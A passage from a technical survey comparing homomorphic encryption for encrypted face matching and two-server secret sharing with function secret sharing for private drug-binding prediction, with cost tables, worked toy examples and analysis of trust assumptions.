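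In document search, the amount of noise needed depends on how many documents support the answer. Razeghi and Rahimi describe systems in which a language model reads each retrieved document separately and a DP mechanism combines its predictions for the next word. If fifty documents support the same answer, removing one barely changes the result, so a little noise is enough. If only one document contains the answer, noise strong enough to hide that document's influence also obscures the answer, which is the same problem a face matcher has.

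## Face matching under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) avoids the trade-off between noise and accuracy for a single match, because it hides the score from the server without changing it. The amount of computation depends almost entirely on how much of the network has to run under encryption. Comparing one encrypted face embedding with 16,384 others takes a quarter of a second on one graphics card. But Ao and Boddeti found in *CryptoFace* (2025) that computing a single embedding from an encrypted photograph took more than 20 minutes on a large server.

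### From one pair to thousands

*Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) made encrypted matching fast enough to be practical. The user's device runs the encoder, scales the embedding to length 1, encrypts it and sends it to a server that stores other encrypted embeddings. The server computes the dot product under encryption, and the device decrypts the score. An earlier system needed 12.8 seconds and 48.7 MB per 512-coordinate embedding to do this. Boddeti used a more efficient scheme, BFV (Brakerski-Fan-Vercauteren). Encrypting each coordinate separately took 0.6 seconds per pair, and packing all the coordinates into one ciphertext reduced this to about 0.01 seconds.

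BFV works on integers, so Boddeti had to round the coordinates. With rounding steps of 0.0025, the system accepted 90.49% of same-person pairs on LFW at a false-match rate of 0.01%, the same share as without encryption. With steps of 0.1, it accepted 84.78%.

De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support*, search a whole database. They use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A trusted enroller computes the embeddings of the people in the database, encrypts them and uploads them. A client encrypts the embedding of a new photograph and asks either whether anyone matches or which entries do. These are the server's times in seconds for the yes-or-no question, without encryption on the client or network transfer:

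| Faces in the database | CPU | RTX 8000 GPU, 48 GB | H200 GPU, 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 32,768 | 4.9 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 65,536 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 131,072 | 11.7 | out of memory | 8.9 |
| 1,048,576 | 89 | – | – |

According to the abstract, one GPU can recognize a face among up to 65,536 in under a second, but the measured time for that many is about 3 seconds, so the sub-second limit is actually 32,768. De Micheli and colleagues also report searching 524,288 faces in 0.22 seconds on eight GPUs. That is 65,536 faces per GPU, searched more than ten times as fast as on the H200, which is hard to explain unless the newer version of their code is much faster.

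The server never sees the query, the stored embeddings, the scores or the answer. The client is supposed to learn only which entries match, or whether any do. But the enroller encrypts the database under the client's key, so a client and server that collude can decrypt everything. Serving several clients requires either a shared key or a separate encrypted copy for each. A dishonest server can also return any ciphertext without being detected. *BioZKFHE* (2026) addresses this problem by making the encrypted scoring verifiable.

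### How BFV and CKKS compute

BFV and CKKS both hide a message behind a mask that only the key holder can remove, and both leave a small error in it. As a toy example, let the secret key be 3, the modulus 1,000,000 and the scale 100. To encrypt 7, the client scales it to 700, adds a random error of 2, and then adds 3 times a random number, say 123,456. The ciphertext consists of the random number and the total, 371,070. Anyone who knows the key can subtract $3\times123{,}456$ from the total to get 702, then divide by the scale to get 7.02. BFV rounds this to 7, while CKKS returns 7.02, and the extra 0.02 is handled like ordinary rounding error.

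Let a second ciphertext hide 9 with an error of 3, so that removing its mask would leave 903. Adding the two ciphertexts gives one that hides 1,605, or 16.05, so the errors simply add up. Multiplying them gives one that hides $702\times903=633{,}906$. The scale is now 10,000, so the result is about 63.39. The error has grown from a few hundredths to 0.39, because multiplication scales each error by the other message. (A product of two masked numbers also contains the square of the key. The server removes this complication with a special public key, in a step called relinearisation.)

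In CKKS, the server next divides by 100 to restore the original scale, which also reduces the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000. Another product would again have a scale of 10,000, so only values below 1 would fit. Real systems start with a much larger modulus, and a ciphertext's levels are the number of such divisions its modulus allows. A computation of multiplicative depth 5 uses 5 levels, however many multiplications it performs in parallel. BFV handles the scale differently, but its modulus also limits the depth.

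In the real schemes, the key, the masks and the messages are polynomials with $N$ coefficients. A larger modulus requires a larger $N$ for the same security, so every extra level makes every operation slower. Boddeti's 16 KB ciphertexts use 1,024 coefficients with what appears to be a 110-bit modulus, but a modulus of that size needs about 4,096 coefficients according to the security tables in common use today. With 4,096 coefficients, Boddeti measured 66 KB and 11 milliseconds per pair, which is still practical.

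Large polynomials have an advantage too, because one ciphertext can hold a whole vector. CKKS offers $N/2$ slots, each holding one number, and an addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. The server can't read or pick out a single slot, but it can rotate the whole vector. To add up the four slots (1, 2, 3, 4), it rotates them by two to get (3, 4, 1, 2), then adds the two vectors to get (4, 6, 4, 6). It rotates the result by one and adds again, so every slot contains 10. For 512 coordinates this takes nine rotations.

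For embeddings normalized to length 1, this dot product is the cosine. All 512 multiplications happen in parallel, and rotations and additions use no levels, so the multiplicative depth is 1. Dividing by the lengths under encryption would take several more levels.

### Packing a database

Boddeti's method compares one pair at a time. The GPU system has $N=2^{15}$ and therefore 16,384 slots, so a single 512-coordinate embedding would leave most of them empty. De Micheli and colleagues fill them with a diagonal layout taken from an earlier system called HyDia. For two faces with embeddings $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the enroller encrypts the diagonals $(a,d)$ and $(b,c)$ instead of the embeddings. The server multiplies $(a,d)$ by the query $(x,y)$, multiplies $(b,c)$ by the rotated query $(y,x)$, and adds the results:

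$$(ax+by,\;\; dy+cx).$$

Each slot now contains one face's complete score. With 512 coordinates, 512 ciphertexts hold 16,384 faces, so the server needs only one ciphertext multiplication for every 32 faces. The CPU version rotates only the query. The GPU version also rotates some partial sums of products, so it can keep fewer rotated copies of the query in memory.

Each rotation distance normally needs its own key of about 30 MB, so 511 distances need roughly 15 GB. On the CPU, De Micheli and colleagues reduce the number of keys to 44 by combining steps of 1 to 22 with steps in multiples of 23. To rotate by 300, for example, the server rotates by 299 and then by 1. The encrypted database remains large, at about 150 KB per face compared with 2 KB unencrypted, which is why the GPUs run out of memory.

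*IDFace* (Kim et al., 2025) changed how embeddings are represented and searched a million encrypted embeddings in 126 milliseconds, about twice the time of an unencrypted search. Michigan State University's *Encrypted Biometric Systems* reports searching 10 million in 3 seconds on one GPU.

### When one vector is in the clear

If whoever computes the score may see one of the two vectors, the score is a linear function of the other, and even the single level is unnecessary. Serengil and Ozpinar (2025), in *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, have a phone compare its own unencrypted embedding with an encrypted one from a server. They use older schemes such as Paillier, which can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply them. Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts adds the messages, and raising a ciphertext to the power $k$ multiplies its message by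 $k$. With the coordinates of $v$ scaled to whole numbers, the phone can therefore compute

$$\mathrm{Enc}(u\cdot v)=\prod_i \mathrm{Enc}(u_i)^{v_i}.$$

In Serengil and Ozpinar's measurements, Paillier was slower than CKKS, although they present it as a faster alternative. With 512 coordinates, one dot product took 1.6 seconds with Paillier and 0.04 seconds with CKKS. Paillier's encrypted embedding was also larger, at 1.0 MB against 0.4 MB. Its advantages are a public key of about 1 KB instead of 45 MB and an encrypted score of 2 KB instead of 300 KB. With one group of settings, the CKKS scores had errors of 1 to 3. A cosine can't differ from the true value by more than 2, so those settings were probably wrong. With the other settings, the error was below 0.002.

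### Thresholds and other non-polynomial functions

HE can only compute polynomials, which are smooth, so the server can't exactly compute a threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1. The server also can't choose its next step based on an encrypted score.

One remedy is to apply a simple polynomial repeatedly. Let $x$ be the score minus the threshold, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$f(x)=\frac{3x-x^3}{2}.$$

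Each application moves positive values towards 1 and negative values towards −1. A value of 0.01, just above the threshold, becomes 0.015 after one step, 0.076 after five and 0.53 after ten. It reaches 0.984 after 13 steps and 0.9996 after 14. Computing each step as $\frac{x}{2}(3-x^2)$ takes a depth of 2, so 14 steps use 28 levels, but the GPU system has at most 11. Most of the steps occur while the value is small, when each one multiplies it by only about 1.5, so a score ten times closer to the threshold needs about six more steps.

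Minimax polynomials are more efficient. For a given degree, a minimax polynomial has the smallest possible maximum error over the chosen range. To get within 0.01 of the right answer for every value at least 0.01 from the threshold, a single minimax polynomial needs a degree of roughly 370. Evaluating it takes only 9 levels, because nine multiplications in a row can reach powers up to 512. It still requires dozens of ciphertext multiplications, so designers often chain several lower-degree minimax polynomials instead.

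De Micheli and colleagues use much less than this. Their GPU version approximates the threshold with a degree-13 polynomial built from Chebyshev polynomials, which uses about 7 levels. If the polynomial stays between −1 and 1, its slope near the middle is at most about 13, so a value of 0.01 becomes at most about 0.13. After this result is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the client decrypts about 0.57 or less and has to round it.

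Rounding usually gives the right answer, because few pairs score so close to the threshold. In a test with 50 photographs and 44,228 enrolled faces, encryption changed one decision out of 2.2 million. But De Micheli and colleagues ran this test on the CPU version, which passes the result through another polynomial to sharpen it. They tested the GPU version only on artificial vectors, where matches were near-copies of the query and non-matches were random, so no score came near the threshold.

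The client also learns more from an output of 0.57 than from a yes or no, because the polynomial is public and the client can work backwards from the decrypted value to narrow down the score. This partly exposes borderline scores, but clear non-matches reveal very little because their measured error was only about $3\times10^{-7}$. Even these small errors add up when the server sums the outputs for all faces to check whether anyone matches. De Micheli and colleagues estimate that beyond about 3.5 million faces, the server would have to subtract the accumulated bias to detect a single match.

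Other common functions are at least as hard:

- ReLU equals $x(1+\mathrm{sign}(x))/2$, so it needs a threshold and one more multiplication, in every layer of a network.
- Division needs a polynomial that imitates $1/x$. This works only over a limited range, because $1/x$ grows without bound near 0.
- The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, and an absolute value needs a threshold too. Finding the best of 16,384 scores by knockout takes 14 rounds. At 10 levels per round, that is a depth of 140.

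A server that runs out of levels can continue by bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and obtains a fresh ciphertext of the same message. This restores most of the levels, although bootstrapping uses some of them. Ao and Boddeti estimate that bootstrapping takes about 100 times as long as a rotation or a multiplication of two ciphertexts. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes about 100 times as long as an addition or a multiplication by a public number. A deep network needs bootstrapping, but an encrypted dot product and a rough threshold can be computed without it.

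### Running the encoder under encryption

In CryptoFace, the client encrypts the photograph itself, and the server runs both the encoder and the comparison. Ao and Boddeti compared it with two earlier designs for encrypted image classification, MPCNN and AutoFHE, which they adapted to faces. All the networks in the table processed 64-by-64-pixel images. Accuracy is the average over five face benchmarks on which guessing would score 50%.

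| | Bootstraps in sequence | Accuracy | Total time | Bootstrapping | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCNN, 44 layers | 43 | 89.6% | 9,845 s | 6,917 s | 807 s |
| MPCNN, 32 layers | 31 | 85.6% | 7,367 s | 4,991 s | 583 s |
| AutoFHE, 32 layers | 8 | 82.7% | 4,001 s | 1,274 s | 17 s |
| CryptoFace | 1 | 89.4% | 1,364 s | 141 s | 13 s |

MPCNN imitates ReLU closely with high-degree minimax polynomials, so it uses up its levels quickly and spends about 70% of its time on bootstrapping. AutoFHE uses polynomials of different degrees in different layers. (Ao and Boddeti reused a choice of degrees made for another dataset, which probably hurt its accuracy.)

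CryptoFace doesn't try to imitate ReLU. It uses a polynomial of degree 2 and trains the network with it from the start, so the weights adapt to the new activation. Computing $ax^2+bx+c$ directly has a depth of 2, one level for the square and one for the multiplication by $a$. Ao and Boddeti move $a$ into the weights of a neighbouring layer, which leaves

$$x^2+\frac{b}{a}x+\frac{c}{a}$$

and a depth of 1. They also cut each photograph into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and give each patch its own shallow network. Each of these networks needs only one bootstrap, and they run in parallel. The server then adds up their outputs to get the embedding.

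At 128 by 128 pixels, CryptoFace runs 16 patch networks instead of 4. Accuracy rises to 91.5% and the time increases only to 1,446 seconds, but the server does about four times as much work. The machine had 96 virtual processors, and CryptoFace used about 270 GB of memory. On LFW, CryptoFace's error rate was 0.8% to 1.2%, depending on the resolution, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary face network in the ScoreShield tests.

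The embeddings come out of the network encrypted, so the client can't normalise them beforehand. The server has to compute $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the squared length of the embedding. CryptoFace replaces this with a quadratic that matches it at the average value of $t$ and at one standard deviation on either side. The approximation is accurate to about 0.001, because the squared lengths of real faces fall in a narrow range. Normalisation takes 2 seconds and the comparison itself 0.3 seconds, together less than 0.2% of the total time. Nearly all the rest is spent computing the embedding.

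CryptoFace avoids the threshold problem by leaving the last step to the client. The server subtracts the threshold from a distance score and returns the encrypted difference. The client then decrypts the difference and checks its sign. Anyone who knows the threshold can compute the exact score from the decrypted difference, although Ao and Boddeti argue that the client learns only whether the faces match. An attacker could use this score in the reconstruction attacks described earlier, with a substitute network to embed the probe photographs.

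Specialized hardware has since made encrypted networks much faster, though not yet for faces. *NPUFHE* (2026) uses Huawei's Ascend AI processor to run a 20-layer network that classifies small images of objects. It took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 811 on a CPU, and its accuracy was 92.21%, against 92.41% without encryption. The network closely approximates its original activation with a polynomial of degree 59, which uses 7 levels each time it is applied, and the network needs 19 bootstraps. A similar speed-up would bring CryptoFace down to about 17 seconds, but this is optimistic because Ao and Boddeti's CPU times already come from a large parallel machine. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) instead learns which polynomial activations suit each network. Its most accurate network, a transformer, needed higher-degree polynomials and more computation than a convolutional one.

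### Leaving the encoder on the device

If the user's device can run the encoder, an encode-then-compare model doesn't need to run it under encryption. The device computes and normalises the embedding in the clear, so the server only has to compute a dot product, and perhaps a threshold, on encrypted data. The encoder can then keep ReLU, full image resolution and its original accuracy. It can also be as deep as the device can handle, because its layers no longer use up multiplicative levels.

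This arrangement makes it easier for a dishonest client to attack the database, because the client can encrypt any vector instead of a real embedding. De Micheli and colleagues acknowledge that an unnormalised query can test individual coordinates. If a client submits 10 in the first coordinate and 0 in the others, a match means that the stored face's first coordinate exceeds a tenth of the threshold. By varying the 10, the client can find that coordinate to about ten bits of precision in ten queries, or all 512 coordinates in about 5,000. When the system reports which entries match, every query tests all the enrolled faces at once. A fixed set of queries that tries about a thousand values for each coordinate could therefore expose the whole database.

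A server that runs the encoder is safer from this attack, since clients who follow its protocol can submit only photographs. It also keeps the encoder's weights secret. A server that accepts embeddings could instead check their length under encryption, but this takes another multiplication and another threshold. A client could still submit any vector of length 1, and Rahimi and colleagues showed that yes-or-no answers to such queries are enough to rebuild a face. In either case, the server therefore needs to limit the number of queries.

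## Drug and protein scoring between two servers

Under homomorphic encryption, a server can only approximate a comparison with a polynomial. Two servers that hold secret shares can compute one exactly, but they have to exchange messages, and a neural network may need thousands of comparisons for a single score. In November 2026, Pentyala and colleagues described the winning entry in Track III of the iDASH 2026 privacy and security competition. The entry predicts how strongly a secret drug binds to a known protein, and it averaged under 10 ms per drug. It is fast partly because its neural network needs few comparisons and partly because a third party does some of the work beforehand. The competition didn't time this preparation, which takes about 15 times as long as the scoring.

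The company that owns the drug wants to keep its structure secret. The protein usually comes from a public database, and the competition made the network's weights public. The company secret-shares the drug between two servers, which return shares of the score, so neither server sees the drug or the score.

### Why neither server can read a sign

When the weights are public, the servers need to communicate only to compute ReLU, which depends on the sign of its input, and the larger of two numbers, which depends on the sign of their difference.

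In arithmetic modulo 256, the values 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so a number is negative exactly when its top bit, the one worth 128, is 1. Suppose the first server holds the share 150. The secret is 7 if the second server holds 113, as in the earlier example, but −7 if it holds 99, because the shares then add up to 249. The first server holds 150 in both cases, so it can't compute the sign from its share alone.

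Combining the top bits of the two shares doesn't help either. The share 150 has a top bit of 1 and 22 left over, while 113 and 99 both have a top bit of 0. With 113, the lower parts add up to $22+113=135$, which is too large for seven bits, so a 1 carries into the top bit and flips it to 0. With 99, they add up to only 121, so nothing carries and the top bit stays 1. The carry depends on the lower bits of both shares, which neither server may reveal to the other.

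The classic remedy is to convert the shares into shares of single bits and add them as on paper. Each carry depends on the previous one and requires a secure AND of two secret bits, for which the servers must exchange messages. One comparison of 64-bit numbers therefore takes about 64 rounds of messages. Faster adding circuits need fewer rounds but send more data.

Other systems compare larger digits. To detect the carry in the example, the servers have to check whether the second server's 113 is greater than 105 while keeping both numbers private. In base 16, 113 has the digits 7 and 1, and 105 has the digits 6 and 9. For each digit, one server prepares a masked answer for each of the 16 possible values of the other server's digit. A protocol called oblivious transfer then lets the other server receive the answer for its own digit without revealing which one it received. Secure ANDs combine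 the results so that a lower digit counts only if all higher digits are equal.

### Comparing with keys prepared in advance

Pentyala and colleagues use function secret sharing (FSS), which needs one round for a sign. It relies on a trusted dealer, who chooses a random mask $r$ for each comparison before anyone submits a drug and gives the servers shares of it. When the servers need the sign of a secret $x$, they add their shares of $r$ to their shares of $x$ and reveal the masked value $\hat x=x+r$. Because $r$ is uniformly random, $\hat x$ carries no information about $x$. The top bit of $x=\hat x-r$ is then

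$$\mathrm{top}(x)=\mathrm{top}(\hat x)\oplus\mathrm{top}(r)\oplus[\hat x_{\text{low}}<r_{\text{low}}],$$

where "low" means all the other bits, the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is ordinary binary subtraction, and the bracket is the borrow.

If the mask is 200, its top bit is 1 and its remaining bits equal 72. When $x$ is −7, stored as 249, the servers reveal $249+200-256=193$, whose top bit is 1 and whose remaining bits equal 65. Since 65 is less than 72, the result is $1\oplus1\oplus1=1$, so $x$ is negative. When $x$ is 7, they reveal 207, whose top bit is also 1 and whose remaining bits equal 79. Since 79 is not less than 72, the result is $1\oplus1\oplus0=0$, so $x$ is not negative.

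The servers know $\hat x$, and the dealer gives them shares of the top bit of $r$. They still need to compare a public number, such as 65, with a secret threshold, here 72. FSS splits a function into two keys, one for each server. The servers evaluate their keys at the same public input and get shares of the function's value. The simplest key is a table. The dealer lists the answer for every input from 0 to 127, which is 1 for inputs below 72 and 0 for the rest, and secret-shares each entry. Each server receives a table of random-looking numbers. To compare 65 with the threshold, both servers look up entry 65 and get shares of 1, but neither can tell from its table where the answers change.

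A table for 64-bit numbers would need $2^{63}$ entries, so the real scheme generates the entries from a binary tree with 63 levels. Each key contains a random 128-bit seed and a short correction for every level. Each server follows the bits of the public number down the tree, using the AES cipher to derive a new seed at each level. The two servers' seeds differ as long as these bits match the threshold's. The first bit that doesn't match decides the comparison, and the corrections make the servers' outputs at that level combine to the right answer. After that, their seeds are identical, so all later outputs cancel. A key takes up about a kilobyte, and the servers can evaluate their keys without communicating.

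To finish a ReLU, the servers need the bit $b$ that is 1 when $x$ is not negative, and they hold it as two bits $b_0$ and $b_1$ with $b=b_0\oplus b_1$. They convert it to ordinary shares with

$$b=b_0+b_1-2b_0b_1,$$

which takes one Beaver multiplication, and then multiply it by $x$, which takes another. A ReLU therefore needs three rounds. Each server sends one 64-bit number to reveal $\hat x$ and two for each multiplication, or 40 bytes in total. The larger of two numbers costs the same, because $\max(u,v)=u+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)$.

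### A network with few comparisons

The competition supplied a reference network, DeepDTAGen, and let teams replace it as long as accuracy stayed within 2%. DeepDTAGen represents the drug as a graph of atoms and multiplies a matrix of atom features by a matrix of bonds. Both matrices are secret, so each product requires Beaver triples and communication between the servers. Pentyala and colleagues replaced DeepDTAGen with SlimDTA, which processes the drug using only comparisons and linear operations with public weights.

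SlimDTA takes the drug as a SMILES string, a line of text that describes a molecule. Models usually start by looking up a vector for each character, but looking up a secret position in a table is inefficient under MPC. The company therefore sends each character as a row of 65 numbers, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this row by the public table picks out the right vector, and each server can do this multiplication alone. Padding every string to the same length hides the size of the drug.

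Three convolution layers then process the drug by combining neighbouring characters. They have 16, 32 and 48 channels, half as many as in an earlier network of the same type, because every channel adds ReLUs. A final step keeps the largest value in each of the 48 channels. A separate tower processes the protein without any protection, since both the protein and the weights are public. The tower can therefore be large with little overhead, and it accounts for 98% of the multiplications and additions that the network would need if nothing were protected.

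A small head combines the 48 numbers for the drug with 96 for the protein. Its first layer is linear, so the servers compute the protein's part in the clear and add it to the secret part. These are the costs for one drug from Davis, a standard set of drug and protein pairs:

| Part of the network | Comparisons | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,312 | 3 |
| Second convolution | 2,528 | 3 |
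| Third convolution | 3,648 | 3 |
| Largest value per channel | 3,600 | 21 |
| Head, first layer | 1,024 | 3 |
| Head, second layer | 512 | 3 |
| Returning the score | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12,624 | 37 |

At 40 bytes per comparison, each server sends 0.505 MB. Finding the largest of 76 values takes seven stages, as in a knockout tournament, so this step uses more than half of the rounds. Averaging the values would need no comparisons, but Pentyala and colleagues found it less accurate.

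SlimDTA is about as accurate as DeepDTAGen on Davis, though it has only 0.8 million parameters, compared with 3.58 million for the part of DeepDTAGen that predicts binding. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on binding and non-binding pairs) averaged about 0.82 over several training runs, compared with 0.820 for DeepDTAGen. The submitted version was the best of those runs and reached 0.848.

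### Rounds, bytes and batches

The time between receiving the shares of the drug and producing the shares of the score is roughly

$$T\approx T_{\text{comp}}+R\,\tau+\frac{S}{BW},$$

where $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the computing time, $R$ the number of rounds, $\tau$ the network delay per round, $S$ the number of bytes sent and $BW$ the bandwidth. With a delay of 1 ms and a link of 1 gigabit per second, SlimDTA's 37 rounds take 37 ms and its 0.505 MB takes 4 ms. Adding bit by bit would need 1,549 rounds and 13.2 MB, or about 1.5 seconds for the rounds and 0.1 seconds for the data.

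Drugs in the same batch can share rounds, because each message can carry the masked values for all of them. In a batch of 64, the 37 ms shrinks to 0.6 ms per drug, but every drug still needs its own 0.505 MB. For large batches the number of bytes therefore matters more than the number of rounds. Pentyala and colleagues measured this on two graphics cards in one machine, with a simulated network. All times are milliseconds per drug:

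| Batch size | Communication | Computation | Total | Total with bit-by-bit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.6 | 56.9 | 67.8 | 386.3 |
| 64 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 20.9 | 252.0 |
| 512 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 219.0 |
| 1,024 | 8.6 | 0.9 | 9.5 | out of memory |

Communication took about twice the estimated 4 ms because both servers' traffic shared one simulated link. At a batch size of 1,024, communication made up 90% of the total time, so faster graphics cards would hardly help. A first version of the code that evaluates the keys, written with the standard library PyTorch, made the whole process 2.9 to 4.3 times slower than the final version, which goes through all 63 levels in a single operation on the graphics card.

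In the competition, which used faster cards and a batch size of 64, the system scored 1,000 drugs from the BindingDB collection in 9.2 seconds, 10,000 in 91.5 seconds, and 1,000 from Davis in 8.1 seconds. The next fastest entries took 14.0, 106.1 and 9.5 seconds. The figure of under 10 ms per drug is an average over batches, so scoring a single drug would take much longer. A batch of 64 took over half a second in the competition, and in the table the computation for a batch takes 0.8 to 0.9 seconds whether it contains 16 drugs or 1,024.

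Rounding made the secure scores differ from those of the unprotected SlimDTA by 0.015% on average, in line with the stated agreement to within 0.02%. Much larger errors occur rarely, when the servers rescale products locally and their two shares wrap around differently. For a number near 1, the chance is about one in four billion per rescaling. With roughly 20,000 rescalings per drug, this would spoil about one score in 200,000, which matters when a company screens a large collection.

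### Where the savings come from

Pentyala and colleagues also calculated what SlimDTA would cost with more secret inputs or without FSS:

| Secret inputs | Method of comparison | Comparisons | Rounds | MB sent by each server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, protein and weights | Bit by bit | about 435,000 | 1,727 | 481 |
| Drug, protein and weights | FSS | about 435,000 | 90 | 41.5 |
| Drug only | Bit by bit | 12,624 | 1,549 | 13.2 |
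| Drug only | FSS | 12,624 | 37 | 0.505 |

From the first row to the last, communication falls by a factor of about 950. FSS accounts for a factor of 12 if it is applied first, and making the protein and weights public accounts for a further factor of 82. Most of the saving therefore comes from the competition's assumptions. The table doesn't show how much the redesign itself saved, because every row uses SlimDTA. Measuring that saving would require running DeepDTAGen under the same protocol.

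Assuming public weights also weakens the reason for using MPC. Pentyala and colleagues acknowledge that the drug's owner could run a public model without help, but suggest that the owner may lack the hardware or a working installation. This is hard to believe for a model as small as SlimDTA, which scores one drug with about 130 million multiplications and additions in the clear. An ordinary laptop can do that in a fraction of a second. The competition makes more sense as a test of how fast the secret part of a computation can be.

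MPC is necessary when the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and every linear layer on the drug then needs Beaver triples. If the protein is also secret, the 41.5 MB in the table takes a third of a second to send at 1 gigabit per second, even when batches share the rounds. If the protein is public, the model's owner can avoid much of this by running the protein tower privately and sharing only its output. An owner willing to publish the drug tower could save more, because the company would run that tower on its own machine and share the 48 resulting numbers. That would leave 1,536 comparisons in the head, 12% of the original number. Encode-then-compare models have the same advantage under HE.

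### Building GELU and softmax from comparisons

Most modern encoders can't use SlimDTA's shortcuts, because they contain smoother functions than ReLU. One is GELU, which is close to 0 for very negative numbers, close to $x$ for large positive ones, and curved in between. Under MPC, the servers can use comparisons to choose a suitable formula for each range. With the bits $b_1=[x\ge-4]$ and $b_2=[x\ge4]$ and a polynomial $p$ that fits the curved part, for example, they can compute

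$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)\approx b_1\,p(x)+b_2\,(x-p(x)).$$

This gives 0 below −4, $p(x)$ between −4 and 4, and $x$ from 4 upwards. The servers always compute the whole expression, so they don't learn which range $x$ is in. $p$ has to be accurate only in the middle range, unlike the polynomials used under HE.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) divides the range into more pieces and uses FSS to look up the coefficients of the right polynomial. Each server receives only shares of the coefficients, and the servers then evaluate the polynomial using Beaver multiplications.

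Softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, takes several steps. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the servers first find the maximum, 2, by comparing the scores in pairs. They subtract it from each score to get 0, −1 and −2, which keeps the exponentials from becoming too large. They then approximate the exponentials piece by piece, as with GELU, and get 1, 0.368 and 0.135. They add these without communicating and get 1.503. Finally, they use another piecewise approximation to find the reciprocal, 0.665, and multiply each exponential by it to get the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

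In *Interflow* (October 2026), Totonchi Asl, Nouri and colleagues measured how the running time of nonlinear functions divides between comparisons and multiplications in two existing systems that compare numbers by oblivious transfer. Comparisons took about 97% of the time for ReLU and for taking maxima. For GELU and softmax, which look like pure arithmetic, comparisons still took 56% to 67% of the time, and multiplications took 29% to 37%.

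These shares depend on the protocol. With FSS, a ReLU sends 40 bytes, 32 for the two multiplications and only 8 for the comparison, because most of the data needed for the comparison is in the keys. On BERT-Base, a widely used text encoder, softmax took 356 ms in Sigma, an earlier FSS system, including 223 ms for exponentials and reciprocals and 93 ms for finding maxima. Ma and colleagues cut the exponentials and reciprocals to 49 ms but the maxima only to 77 ms, so comparing scores takes nearly half of their remaining softmax time.

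The number of operations is a bigger problem than the overhead of each one. BERT-Base has 12 layers with 12 attention units each, and for a text of 128 tokens, every unit applies softmax to 128 lists of 128 scores. Finding the maxima alone takes 2.3 million comparisons, 185 times SlimDTA's total, and the model also computes 4.7 million GELUs. Joint matching models have the same problem. In the graph matching network described earlier, every node needs a softmax over all the nodes of the other graph. For two graphs of 100 nodes each, finding the maxima takes 19,800 comparisons per layer, more than SlimDTA needs for a whole score.

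Ma and colleagues measured 1.02 seconds of computation for BERT-Base and projected a total of 3.36 seconds on a fast local network. Sending the data takes 1.78 seconds of that, and the remaining 0.56 seconds implies about 1,100 rounds at 0.5 ms each. On a slower network with a 4 ms delay, the same rounds take 4.5 seconds and the total is 9.94 seconds.

### The work before the clock starts

FSS is fast during scoring because the dealer has already done much of the computation. Every comparison needs a new mask and new keys, since reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two secret values. The dealer in the iDASH system needs 78 seconds for a batch of 512 drugs, or about 150 ms per drug, while scoring takes 10 ms per drug. With one dealer, the servers would therefore be scoring only about a fifteenth of the time.

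Pentyala and colleagues put the keys at more than 10 MB per drug for each server, and more than a terabyte for 100,000 drugs. Sending 10 MB at 1 gigabit per second takes 80 ms, again much longer than the scoring. This is close to the 13.2 MB that bit-by-bit addition sends during scoring, so FSS mostly moves the data transfer to before scoring. That helps a company that can prepare overnight and wants quick answers during the day, but it does little for a service that is busy around the clock.

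Larger models need far more single-use material. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) report 17.1 GB for one 128-token BERT-Base query and 256 GB for one query to the language model LLaMA2-7B. Ma and colleagues measured 18.1 GB for BERT-Base with Sigma and reduced it to 13.7 GB. Their system generated this material in 1.08 seconds, so the dealer in the iDASH system is probably slow because of how it was programmed. Delivering the material is harder to speed up. At 1 GB per second, eight times the bandwidth in the iDASH tests, 17.1 GB takes about 17 seconds to arrive, while a graphics card can compute the embedding without protection in milliseconds.

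Preparation can also delay the scoring itself when storage is limited. The systems that Totonchi Asl and colleagues studied need no dealer, because the two parties generate their random values together and store them for later. On a small device running an image network, the store was so small that the device had to stop and refill it 2,269 times during one prediction. Refilling took 43% of the processor time spent on comparisons, compared with 17.5% on an ordinary computer with a larger store.

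### Trusting the dealer and the servers

The dealer never sees the drug but knows every mask. If the dealer passed the masks to one server, that server could subtract them from the revealed values and recover every ReLU input. Because the weights are public, it could then very probably work out the drug. The two servers could also reconstruct the drug directly by pooling their shares. The system therefore needs three separate organisations, no two of which may collude against the company.

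Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* that relying on a trusted third party weakens security and hinders practical deployment. They have the two servers generate the keys together, which removes one party that could betray the company but slows preparation. According to Xue and colleagues, this joint key generation takes a round of communication for every level of the tree.

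The iDASH system also assumes that both servers are semi-honest. A server that breaks the rules could add an error to its shares and make a promising drug look useless without being detected. It could also learn about the secret values, for example by adding 5 to a masked value before a comparison. The sign changes only if the secret number was between −5 and −1, so a server that can find out whether the final score changed learns whether the number was in that range.

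Protecting against such malicious servers requires authentication tags on all shares and a check after each exchange, which nearly doubles the number of rounds. Xue and colleagues estimate that for BERT-Base, this protection increases the prepared material from 17.1 to 37.6 GB and the total time on a fast local network, including delivery of the material, from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds.

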